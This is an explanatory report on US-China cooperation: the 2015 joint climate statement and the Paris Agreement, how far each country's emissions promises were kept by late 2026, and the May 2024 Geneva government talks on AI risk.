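The case that the two countries acted as brokers rests largely on a second joint text, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (Obama and Xi, 2015). The statement, issued on 25 September during Xi's state visit to Washington, set out a common position on several unsettled parts of the Paris deal.

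The hardest of these was transparency, meaning how countries report their emissions and who checks the reports. China had long resisted outside review. At Copenhagen in 2009, Stern recalled on the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa to argue about it. After 45 minutes to an hour they accepted "international consultations and analysis" of what developing countries reported. In 2015 Xi went further and endorsed an "enhanced transparency system" that would include reporting and review. Some of the language in the statement reappears almost word for word in the Paris Agreement:

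| Subject | Obama and Xi, September 2015 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of transparency | "to build mutual trust and confidence and promote effective implementation" | "to build mutual trust and confidence and to promote effective implementation" |
| Who gets leeway | "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities" | "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" |
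| Finance from other countries | "encourage such support by other countries willing to do so" | "encouraged to provide or continue to provide such support voluntarily" |
| Long-term plans | "mid-century strategies for the transition to low-carbon economies" | "long-term low greenhouse gas emission development strategies" |

The words "that need it" were the compromise on transparency. China won easier rules for developing countries, but the United States kept them from applying automatically to all of those countries. In principle, a country as capable as China would have to explain why it needed them.

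Governments also disagreed over who should pay to help poorer countries. In Lima, developed countries had wanted to extend the call for money to others "in a position to do so", according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Lima* (2017). That phrase could have covered China, but governments settled for recognising "complementary support" from others. Obama and Xi moved a little further by encouraging contributions from any country "willing" to make them, which left the choice to China. Xi then volunteered 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, through a new Chinese fund for developing countries, which let China keep control of the money without accepting a duty to give more. Obama reaffirmed an American pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN-backed channel.

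Similar wording is weaker evidence here than in Lima. Governments had asked for a negotiating text of the treaty by May 2015, so Obama's and Xi's officials may have taken phrases from a draft that already had wide support. Telling which phrases the two governments contributed would require comparing the successive drafts. Either way, their endorsement showed other delegations that the two countries most likely to fight over transparency could accept the same wording.

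The 2014 announcement did not win over every other country. *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement*, published that day by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that a wide divide remained, particularly with developing countries reluctant to accept formal commitments. A month later, officials from all the countries held what Stern called a very acrimonious meeting, at which developing countries opposed much of what the Americans wanted. Obama and Xi reaffirmed their two texts when the Paris conference opened, yet Stern was still "wrestling" with the Chinese two days before the conference ended.

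The partnership did prove useful on the last afternoon. A paragraph on targets in the final draft mistakenly used "shall", which creates a legal duty, where everyone had agreed on "should", which does not. The Americans could not accept binding targets. Fixing the word took 90 minutes, because some countries suspected a trick and others wondered what they could get in return for agreeing. Stern said the Chinese were very supportive. New Zealand had proposed the broader solution of voluntary targets with binding rules on reporting.

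### Hangzhou and the 55 per cent rule

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement would take effect only 30 days after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had formally joined. On 31 March 2016 Obama and Xi promised to sign on 22 April, the first day possible, and to join that year. They handed their documents for joining to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, in Hangzhou on 3 September, the day the White House issued *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016).

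For this purpose the UN used the latest emissions that countries had reported by the day they adopted the agreement. Its list gave China 20.09 per cent of the world total and the United States 17.89 per cent. (China's real share was higher, but the last inventory it had submitted was for 2005.)

| | Share of listed emissions |
|---|---|
| China | 20.09% |
| United States | 17.89% |
| Both together | 37.98% |
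| Still needed to reach 55% | 17.02% |
| All other countries | 62.02% |

The United States and China made up only 2 of the 55 parties needed for the Paris Agreement to take effect, but they supplied more than two-thirds of the required share of global emissions. About two dozen countries had joined before them, but most were small, and together they accounted for around 1 per cent of emissions.

If the United States and China had both stayed out, the other countries would have needed 55 of their combined 62.02 points, or 89 per cent of the remaining emissions. Russia, with 7.53 points, did not join until 2019, and without it the rest would have reached 54.49 per cent, just short of the threshold. If only China had joined, the others would have needed 34.91 points, or 56 per cent of the remaining emissions. If only the United States had joined, they would have needed 60 per cent. Either country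 could therefore have made early entry into force feasible, and together they made it fairly easy.

The European Union's ratification took the total past the threshold on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule but took more than seven years, because after Bush's withdrawal it needed Russia to ratify. The Paris Agreement's speed turned out to matter, since four days after it entered into force Americans elected Trump, who would take the United States out.

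This had the most measurable effect of anything the two governments did together after the 2014 announcement in Beijing. But it followed from decisions they made in 2016, and the announcement contributed only by starting their habit of acting together.

### Who made Paris possible?

In March 2016 Obama and Xi wrote that their countries had played "a critical role" in crafting the Paris Agreement, and in Hangzhou they called their leadership "a major contributor" to it. Robyn Eckersley, a political scientist who has studied American and Chinese climate leadership, notes that both countries are widely recognised as having played a leading role. That recognition does not prove their influence, however, and there are several good rival explanations for the agreement.

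French diplomacy was another factor. Stern said that having a capable American ally in the chair made "a huge difference". He had seen talks run less well in Copenhagen, where someone leaked a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to only some countries. Delegates were furious, and developing countries repeatedly stayed away from the smaller meetings the Danes tried to arrange.

Another is the alliance of poorer and richer countries that became known as the High Ambition Coalition. The EU had brought an earlier version together in 2011 to win the mandate for the new talks. After the bad meeting in October 2015, European and American officials began reviving it. Stern called the role of Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, crucial. Stern thought well over 100 countries eventually associated themselves with the coalition.

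Comparing the treaty with the joint statements gives a rough idea of how much credit the two countries deserve. Obama and Xi's 2014 and 2015 texts mentioned only a 2°C limit on warming. In Paris, governments also agreed to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C, which island states facing rising seas had demanded for years. They agreed to submit new targets every five years, whereas the two presidents had only asked for more ambition "over time". The most demanding parts of the agreement therefore went beyond the joint texts. China and the United States' influence is clearest in the clauses on differentiation and transparency, where the two had been the main opponents.

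The effect of falling energy costs is harder to separate out. Solar panels cost about three-quarters less in 2014 than at the end of 2009, which made climate targets cheaper for every country to meet. This could have contributed to both the Beijing announcement and the Paris Agreement. If so, some of the announcement's apparent effect on the agreement was due to lower prices.

The closest thing to a test is the Copenhagen summit, where the two countries were openly at odds and governments failed to adopt even a modest political accord. But by 2015 the hosts, the design of the deal, the price of solar power and the Chinese leadership had also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much the improvement in US–China relations contributed. It does fit the more limited conclusion that a public fight between the two largest emitters would probably have wrecked the Paris talks. Their agreement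 was not enough to secure a deal, as the acrimonious negotiations of October 2015 show.

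## Were the climate promises kept, and did they outlast their authors?

The United States missed its 2014 target by a wide margin. China has already passed its target for non-fossil energy, and its carbon dioxide emissions seem likely to peak before 2030. The Beijing announcement contributed little to either country's result, and the cooperation it led to broke down in 2017, 2022 and 2025.

| Promise in 2014 | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
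|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below 2005 | 2025 | About 18% below; missed |
| Peak in China's CO2 emissions | Around 2030, earlier if possible | Roughly flat since early 2024; probably on course |
| Non-fossil sources at about 20% of China's primary energy | 2030 | Above 20% in 2025; met early |

### The American target

*Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that American emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025, to 18 per cent below their 2005 level. That is 8 to 10 percentage points short of the target. The firm's projections imply that 2005 emissions were about 6.5 billion tonnes, so the gap is roughly 520 to 650 million tonnes a year, more than a third of what American power stations emit.

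The estimate covers all greenhouse gases. Like the American target, it is a net figure, which subtracts the carbon dioxide that forests and soils absorb. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, from the University of Maryland, puts 2024 emissions at 6,205 million tonnes gross and 5,299 million net. Using gross emissions instead would not bring the United States to its target, since they were only about 17 per cent below 2005 levels in 2023, as CBS News reported.

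A university compiled that inventory because the federal government had stopped publishing one. The UN climate convention requires the United States to submit a national inventory by 15 April each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released nothing in April 2025, and the campaign group EDF had to obtain the finished report through a legal request (*Freedom of Information Act documents for the EPA's greenhouse gas inventory*, 2025). According to Chemnick's *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in* (2026), the EPA then abandoned the work altogether. There may therefore never be an official American figure for 2025. Ten years earlier, Obama's negotiators had pressed China to open its emissions reports to review.

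The cold winter of 2025 made the result worse but did not determine it. Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2024* found that US emissions in 2024 were still only about 20 per cent below 2005 levels.

The target was meant to double the pace of American cuts, to at least 2.3 per cent a year. Rhodium Group puts 2025 emissions at 6 per cent below 2019, which implies that 2019 emissions were about 13 per cent below 2005 (1 − 0.82 ÷ 0.94). The average cut works out at 1.0 per cent a year both from 2005 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2025.

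### What moved American emissions?

Most of the fall came from burning less coal. Hydraulic fracturing made natural gas cheap, and gas plants emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as coal plants. Wind and solar power also became cheaper, and many states required utilities to buy them. Coal generation has shrunk by 64 per cent since 2007, according to Rhodium Group. Higher gas prices had the opposite effect in 2025, when the benchmark price rose by 58 per cent and coal generation by 13 per cent.

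Obama's power-plant rule is a useful test of how much federal policy mattered. The rule was the main measure behind his target, and it aimed to cut the sector's carbon dioxide emissions to 32 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it had taken effect, and Trump's EPA later repealed it. Power companies still reached the 32 per cent level in 2019, eleven years early, because of market forces, including cheaper gas. The rule would have mattered more if gas had stayed expensive.

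Pandemic lockdowns pushed US emissions to about a fifth below 2005 levels in 2020, so the United States met Obama's earlier goal of a 17 per cent cut by that year, which it had been on course to miss. Emissions rebounded as people travelled again and factories reopened.

The evidence that Trump is to blame for the 2025 result is weak. Rhodium Group judges that his second-term policies had no meaningful effect on emissions that year. In his first term he cancelled rules that would have helped, but projections from early 2017 already showed Obama's policies falling short of 26 per cent. Obama's White House had been too optimistic in claiming that existing law would be enough. Congress passed no large climate law until the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, whose tax credits for clean energy came too late to do much by 2025.

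Trump's effect will probably be clearer in later years. In 2024 Rhodium Group expected 2035 emissions to be 38 to 56 per cent below 2005 levels. After Congress cut the tax credits in 2025 and the administration began repealing climate rules, Rhodium lowered its projection to 26 to 35 per cent. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 26 to 29 per cent by 2030, so the country may reach Obama's target about five years late.

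### Has China peaked?

Xi's promise concerned only carbon dioxide, and the most closely watched estimates of it come from Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. He combines official energy statistics with commercial data to estimate emissions from fossil fuels and cement. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’*, found a fall of 0.3 per cent in 2025. The next year was bumpier:

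| Period | Change on a year earlier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | +2% | Grid operators wasted more wind and solar power |
| April–June 2026 | −1% | Oil use fell during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz |
| July–September 2026 | −3.1% | Less coal power and less transport fuel |

Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that China's emissions fell by about 0.5 per cent in the first nine months. He dates the peak so far to March 2024.

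The Global Carbon Project also expects China's emissions to fall in 2026, but says this follows "two years of low emissions growth". That implies emissions still rose slightly in 2025, whereas Myllyvirta estimates that they fell slightly. The two estimates differ by tenths of a per cent, which is less than anyone can measure reliably, so they support a plateau but can't prove a peak. For comparison, the project's estimate that world emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026 has a range from −1.5 to +0.6 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

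Part of the latest fall in emissions may not last. The war with Iran closed the strait that much of China's oil passes through, and Myllyvirta told AFP that he expects "some kind of a rebound" in oil use if prices come down (Arab News, *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war*, 2026). He also thinks oil use had very probably peaked before the war. Glen Peters, a researcher at the Global Carbon Project, warns that one year's fall "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change".

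Coal is the larger uncertainty. China had 204 gigawatts of coal power under construction in mid-2026, according to Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (2026). Average running hours are falling, and new plants do not have to run at full capacity, but their owners will want to use them.

The promise is almost impossible to break before the 2030s, since a peak in 2029 or 2031 would still count as "around 2030". But it set no ceiling on emissions, and that turned out to matter. The Tsinghua and MIT researchers had projected a plateau of about 10 billion tonnes from 2025 with an accelerated effort, or about 12 billion from 2035 without one. China's share of the Global Carbon Project's world total comes to about 12.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Some of the difference may come from cement, which the two counts may treat differently. Even so, China seems to have reached a plateau on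 the accelerated schedule, but close to the 12 billion tonnes projected without the accelerated effort.

### The 20 per cent that depends on a definition

According to China's official statistics, the non-fossil share of energy was just under 20 per cent in 2024 and over 20 per cent in 2025. The government had itself brought the deadline for reaching about 20 per cent forward to 2025 in its 2021 five-year plan. By then, Xi had already promised about 25 per cent by 2030.

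China's counting method makes the share look larger. Its statisticians count a unit of wind or solar electricity as the energy in the coal that a power station would have burned to produce it. If that power station turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, each unit of wind power counts as 2.5 units of primary energy. Without the conversion, an official share of 20 per cent would be about 9 per cent (8 ÷ 88), assuming that all the non-fossil energy is electricity. The method is standard, and China also used it for the 9.8 per cent reported for 2013, so the share did double.

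News reports often give a higher number, the share of electricity. In the first half of 2026, coal supplied less than half of China's electricity for the first time, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*. This does not directly measure progress on the 2014 promise, which also covers fuel burned in vehicles, furnaces and boilers.

By October 2026 China had over 2,000 gigawatts of wind and solar power alone, according to its National Energy Administration, up from about 120 gigawatts at the end of 2014. It built roughly twice the 800 to 1,000 gigawatts that the White House had thought necessary, but reached the promised share of non-fossil energy only about five years early, because solar panels and wind turbines run for fewer hours than nuclear plants and China's energy demand kept growing.

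### Factories and unfinished flats

Industrial policy is one of the two main domestic causes of China's plateau. The government had supported solar manufacturing and electric vehicles since before 2014, partly to build export industries and partly to reduce dependence on imported oil. In September 2026, electric models (including plug-in hybrids) made up 67 per cent of new passenger car sales and half of heavy truck sales. In the third quarter, output from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by more than twice as much as total demand for electricity.

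The other cause is the property slump that began in 2021, which has reduced demand for cement and steel. Myllyvirta estimates that cement emissions fell by 7 per cent in 2025 while emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1 per cent, so that year's small decline came entirely from cement. Clean energy was still the main restraint on emissions, because without it growing electricity demand would have increased coal use. But if developers had kept building at the old rate, China's emissions would probably not have fallen in 2025.

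The agreement with Obama explains little of this. Having the 20 per cent goal in national plans may have helped a little, but the Chinese leadership had strong reasons to build these industries anyway. China went far beyond what Xi had promised Obama, so the promise was probably not its reason for building them.

### The first exit and the first return

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He also stopped payments to the Green Climate Fund, after Obama had delivered $1 billion of the $3 billion he pledged. The Climate Change Working Group, set up in 2013, lapsed.

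Leaving the Paris Agreement took longer. Parties could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and they then had to wait another year. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden submitted a new acceptance on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and the country rejoined on 19 February, after 107 days outside the agreement. Because of the notice rules, the United States was a party for almost all of Trump's term, although he opposed the agreement and could not be made to carry it out.

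Xi kept China in the Paris Agreement despite the American exit, and he strengthened China's commitments. On 22 September 2020, six weeks before the exit took effect, he told the UN General Assembly that China's emissions would peak "before 2030" and that the country would become carbon neutral before 2060. Six years earlier, Xie had refused to accept "by 2030". Xi made the stronger promise without any American counterpart, when relations between the two governments were very poor.

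The joint work on refrigerants lasted better than the rest. In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali adopted a binding amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. American manufacturers supported the change because they made the replacement chemicals. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs, and Trump signed it. China accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2021, and the Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, support that Obama could not have won for a treaty on carbon dioxide.

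### Glasgow, Taiwan and Sunnylands

Kerry returned as Biden's climate envoy in 2021, and Xie came out of retirement to negotiate with him. On 10 November 2021, during the UN conference in Glasgow, they issued a joint declaration on climate action in the 2020s. The two governments agreed to set up a working group and cooperate on methane, a gas that warms the climate far more strongly than carbon dioxide but lasts only about a decade in the air. China said it would draw up a national plan for methane. It also repeated Xi's promise from that April to reduce coal consumption during its 2026–2030 five-year plan.

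The working group had barely begun when Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and treats such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, including the suspension of climate talks. Kerry replied that the decision "punishes the world" rather than the United States.

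The talks stayed suspended for a little over three months, until Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November. The direct effect on emissions was probably negligible, since Chinese officials did not cancel any solar farms or coal rules over Pelosi's trip. But the two governments lost time. Their joint work on methane, which they had planned to start in the first half of 2022, did not get properly under way until late 2023. The episode also showed that Beijing could stop talking about climate to protest about something else, with few consequences for itself.

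Kerry and Xie issued one more statement, the Sunnylands statement, on 14 November 2023, the day before the Woodside summit. In it, they promised to put the Glasgow working group into operation, two years after creating it. Three other clauses in the statement are specific enough to check.

China had published its methane plan a week earlier. The plan sets goals for capturing gas from coal mines and treating manure, but no target for total methane emissions. China has also never joined the American and European pledge to cut methane worldwide by 30 per cent this decade. The two governments did hold a summit on methane and other gases at the UN conference in Dubai that December, where Biden's EPA announced strict limits on leaks from oil and gas wells. Rhodium Group notes that Trump's EPA has since targeted those limits for repeal.

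Both countries supported efforts to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. Nearly 200 governments adopted this goal in Dubai a month later, but it did not originate with Kerry and Xie, since the G20 countries had used similar words in September. China has since built renewables fast enough to make the global goal look more achievable, but for the same reasons it was building them before the statement.

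**Electricity emissions.** The two countries also said they expected "meaningful absolute" cuts in power-sector emissions during the 2020s, once these had peaked. Neither yet has a convincing downward trend. American power emissions rose by 3.8 per cent in 2025, the second annual increase in a row. China's fell by 3.2 per cent in the first half of 2025 and rose by 3.0 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Myllyvirta, before coal generation fell again in the summer.

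The coal promise from Glasgow has fared worse. Xi had said that China would gradually reduce coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, but Chinese planners now want it to "enter a plateau" in those years. Chinese leaders became more attached to coal after the power shortages of 2021, so blaming Trump for the change would go too far. But no American envoy can now hold them to the earlier wording.

### Out of Paris, and leaving the convention

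Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so this exit took one year instead of more than three. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notice to other parties, records that the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and would leave on 27 January 2026. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*.

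On 7 January 2026 he went further than in his first term and signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention as well. No country had announced before that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief. The UN received the notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect one year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

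The second step makes a return harder. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that the Senate approved the convention without opposition in 1992, and that Obama and Biden relied on that approval to join the Paris Agreement without another vote. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the 1992 vote would still cover rejoining. If it would not, rejoining would require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which the Paris Agreement was designed to avoid.

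Trump has also dropped Biden's 2035 target of cutting emissions to 61 to 66 per cent below 2005 levels. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the UN's annual review of climate pledges now projects 2.6°C of warming this century if other countries carry out their pledges, up 0.3°C from a comparable estimate a year earlier. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN's experts hold the United States responsible for a large part of the deterioration. Some of the deterioration is only on paper, because the United States was not on course to meet Biden's target even before Trump abandoned it.

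Climate was also missing from the main reported results of the Trump–Xi meetings of September and November 2026, which concerned trade, technology and AI. In 2014 it had been the main achievement of a summit between the two countries' presidents.

### China's target for 2035

On 24 September 2025, one day after Trump told the UN that climate change was a "con job", Xi announced China's next climate target by video link. China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, and try to do better. It would also raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30 per cent and expand wind and solar capacity to 3,600 gigawatts. The government submitted the target to the UN that November as part of its nationally determined contribution, the climate plan each country sets for itself under the Paris Agreement.

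China's 2035 target was its first promise of an absolute cut in emissions. It also covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which closes two of the gaps in the 2014 promise. Kerry and Xie had agreed at Sunnylands that both countries' 2035 targets would have this coverage. Biden's target did, so both governments initially kept that clause, and China still kept it after the United States dropped out.

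The targets are much less impressive than the coverage suggested. A cut of 7 to 10 per cent over ten years is 0.7 to 1.1 per cent a year, about the rate at which American emissions have fallen since 2005 without a consistent national policy. The capacity goal requires China to add about 175 gigawatts of wind and solar a year from late 2026, but it added more than 200 gigawatts of solar alone in 2023. Xi gave no date or level for the peak. If emissions rose by another 3 per cent before falling, a 10 per cent cut from the peak would leave them about 7 per cent below today's level.

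China has therefore stood by its promise without the United States, but at a level close to what it was likely to do anyway. Xi had other reasons to keep the promise, since China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and its exporters gain when other countries stick to their climate plans. China had also agreed on the wording with the European Union in a July 2025 joint statement on climate, in which both promised 2035 targets covering all sectors and all gases.

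The Europeans had no more success than the Americans in getting Beijing to change its numbers. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called China's target "clearly disappointing". China has also shown little interest in taking over the American role in the UN talks. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the November 2026 conference in Antalya by who filled the gap the United States had left. According to dpa-AFX, Beijing said beforehand that it wanted to discuss "old problems", meaning rich countries' inadequate emissions cuts and funding.

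## What happened at the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024?

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside on 15 November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Kerry and Xie had issued their climate statement at Sunnylands the day before, after years of meetings as climate envoys, but American and Chinese officials had never held formal talks on AI, and the presidents gave them little to work from.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, in which the leaders affirm "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) mentions the talks but not risk or safety, though the report is only two sentences long. Biden told the press that experts from both countries would work out "what's useful and what's not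 useful", but did not elaborate.

### The pledge that did not come

*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, a South China Morning Post report by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but the presidents made neither promise.

Others doubted the story from the start. Matt Murray, a senior American official for the Asia-Pacific summit, said beforehand that he did not expect an agreement on AI. Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, an issue of his China newsletter, that a pledge would shock him. He had heard that the two sides might set up a working group on AI, and that Chinese officials wanted to use it to complain about American technology controls. Chinese officials made similar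 complaints at the Geneva talks six months later.

A pledge on drones would have run into a problem of definition. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains that Chinese officials tend to count a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and no one can switch it off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would have covered almost nothing. American officials preferred voluntary norms for "responsible" military use of AI, and had persuaded 45 other countries to endorse a declaration on it, but China had refused.

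Joe Wang, a former US National Security Council official, called the nuclear half "the lowest-hanging fruit". But American diplomats had just removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from their own declaration because it was putting off other governments. Biden and Xi did not agree on human control of these weapons for another year.

### Lowering expectations

The two governments did not settle on a meeting until April 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to it in Beijing, according to TechCentral. On 10 May, four days before the talks, American officials briefed reporters and tried to lower expectations. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* quotes one of them as saying, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement."

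U.S. officials wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, how each government handles them at home, and the role of international rules. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) adds that they planned to describe the voluntary commitments American companies had made and the safety tests the U.S. government required. They would not comment when asked about a nuclear pledge.

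Before the meeting, US officials publicly ruled out joint research "in any matter" and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Those policies were chiefly export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that Chinese officials still used the meeting to seek a reversal of the controls and to propose joint research and development projects.

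### Who was in the room?

About nine officials from each side met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May and talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024).

The leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce writes the export controls, so the Chinese delegates could complain about them directly to the agency responsible, though its officials had no mandate to negotiate.

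Yang Tao led the Chinese side. He ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. With him were officials from:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and had written China's rules on AI-generated content
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
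- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang Yi directs.

Chhabra and Center, who led the American delegation, worked on technology, while Yang, who led the Chinese delegation, worked on US affairs. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the legal scholar Karman Lucero attributes this difference to how each government saw the meeting. In Lucero's account, the Americans wanted to discuss particular dangers of AI, but Chinese leaders saw the meeting as primarily about relations with Washington, which they considered too important to leave to technical experts.

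Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's NSC, gives a harsher account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls". The list of agencies does not fully support this, since four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or the economy. But the published lists do not show who spoke, so representatives of those four bodies may have said nothing.

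### No one from defence

Neither government listed a defence body in either delegation. Before the talks, American officials had left open whether the Pentagon would take part, but the White House announcement listed only the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and the Chinese account lists the same three. A defence official could still have attended, since both lists name agencies rather than individuals, but their agreement makes that unlikely.

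Military subjects came up despite the absence. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that one American official said beforehand that the delegation would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI. The Japan Times reports that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

It did limit what the delegates could do about those subjects. Part of the NSC's job is to coordinate the Pentagon with other departments, so Chhabra could at least present a position that American commanders had seen. Yang was at a disadvantage because the Chinese armed forces answer to the party's Central Military Commission, which sent no one, and a foreign ministry department has no authority over the military's use of AI. The delegates could agree that a computer should not start a war, but they could not have worked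 out what either military would have to change.

### The two readouts, line by line

Each government published its own account the next day. China's foreign ministry posted its account on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
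| Topics | Each side's approach to "AI safety and risk management" | Risks of AI, global governance and other concerns |
| Aim for AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Benefits | Sustainable development in richer and poorer countries | Economic and social development |
| Global rules | A "global consensus"; no forum named | A global framework, with the United Nations in the lead |
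| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| Next steps | The United States affirmed the need for "open lines of communication" | Both sides would keep carrying out what Xi and Biden agreed |

The English translation softens the Chinese in two places. In the Geopolitechs version, the delegates discussed "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase, *gezi guanqie*, refers to each side's own concerns. The word translated as "pressure", *daya*, is closer to "suppression".

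Chinese officials claimed slightly more agreement than the Americans did. In the Chinese account, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what the presidents had decided in California. In the White House account, the only thing the two sides did together was exchange views.

Although the meeting was about risk, neither government's readout named a particular danger, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control. The Americans came closest with "misuse", but Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the NSC's spokesperson had not explained the word. The best clue comes from the official who spoke to Radio Free Asia and accused China of deploying AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that harmed American and allied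 security. The shared fear of a computer starting a nuclear war appears in neither readout.

The disagreement over global rules was partly about which countries would help write them. Every country has a seat at the UN, and China can expect support there from developing countries with no leading AI companies of their own. American officials also worked through the UN, but China-US Focus notes that they gave most of their attention to the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. One American official told reporters that the two countries were "in a competition to shape the rules of the road".

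### What the Americans say happened

More detail came out two years later, when the Trump administration was considering talks of its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, and the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

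Center gave a similar account in a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found the Chinese officials "professional and courteous" but thought they "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and sought geopolitical advantage. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

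These accounts fit the Chinese readout, which singles out American restrictions, so China clearly complained about chips. The judgement about its motives is less certain, because it comes from only one side of the talks and McGuire was using it to argue for tighter export controls. The same behaviour also has a simpler explanation. Lucero reports that many Chinese experts thought the dangers Washington described were distant, whereas the controls were already hurting Chinese companies, and that some saw the whole American approach as a way to keep China in second place. An official who believed that would have talked about chips even without trying to gain an advantage.

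### What followed in 2024

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or joint project, but this is weak evidence that they failed, because the Americans had wanted neither. The two sides also set no date for a second round, which is stronger evidence of failure because the Americans had presented the meeting as groundwork for later ones.

For a few months a second round looked likely. In June Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said Washington wanted to continue the talks and suggested the two governments compare how they get advanced systems to follow human values. Sullivan then met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to China Daily, they agreed to hold the second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) says they discussed "next steps" on AI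 safety and risk but does not mention another round.

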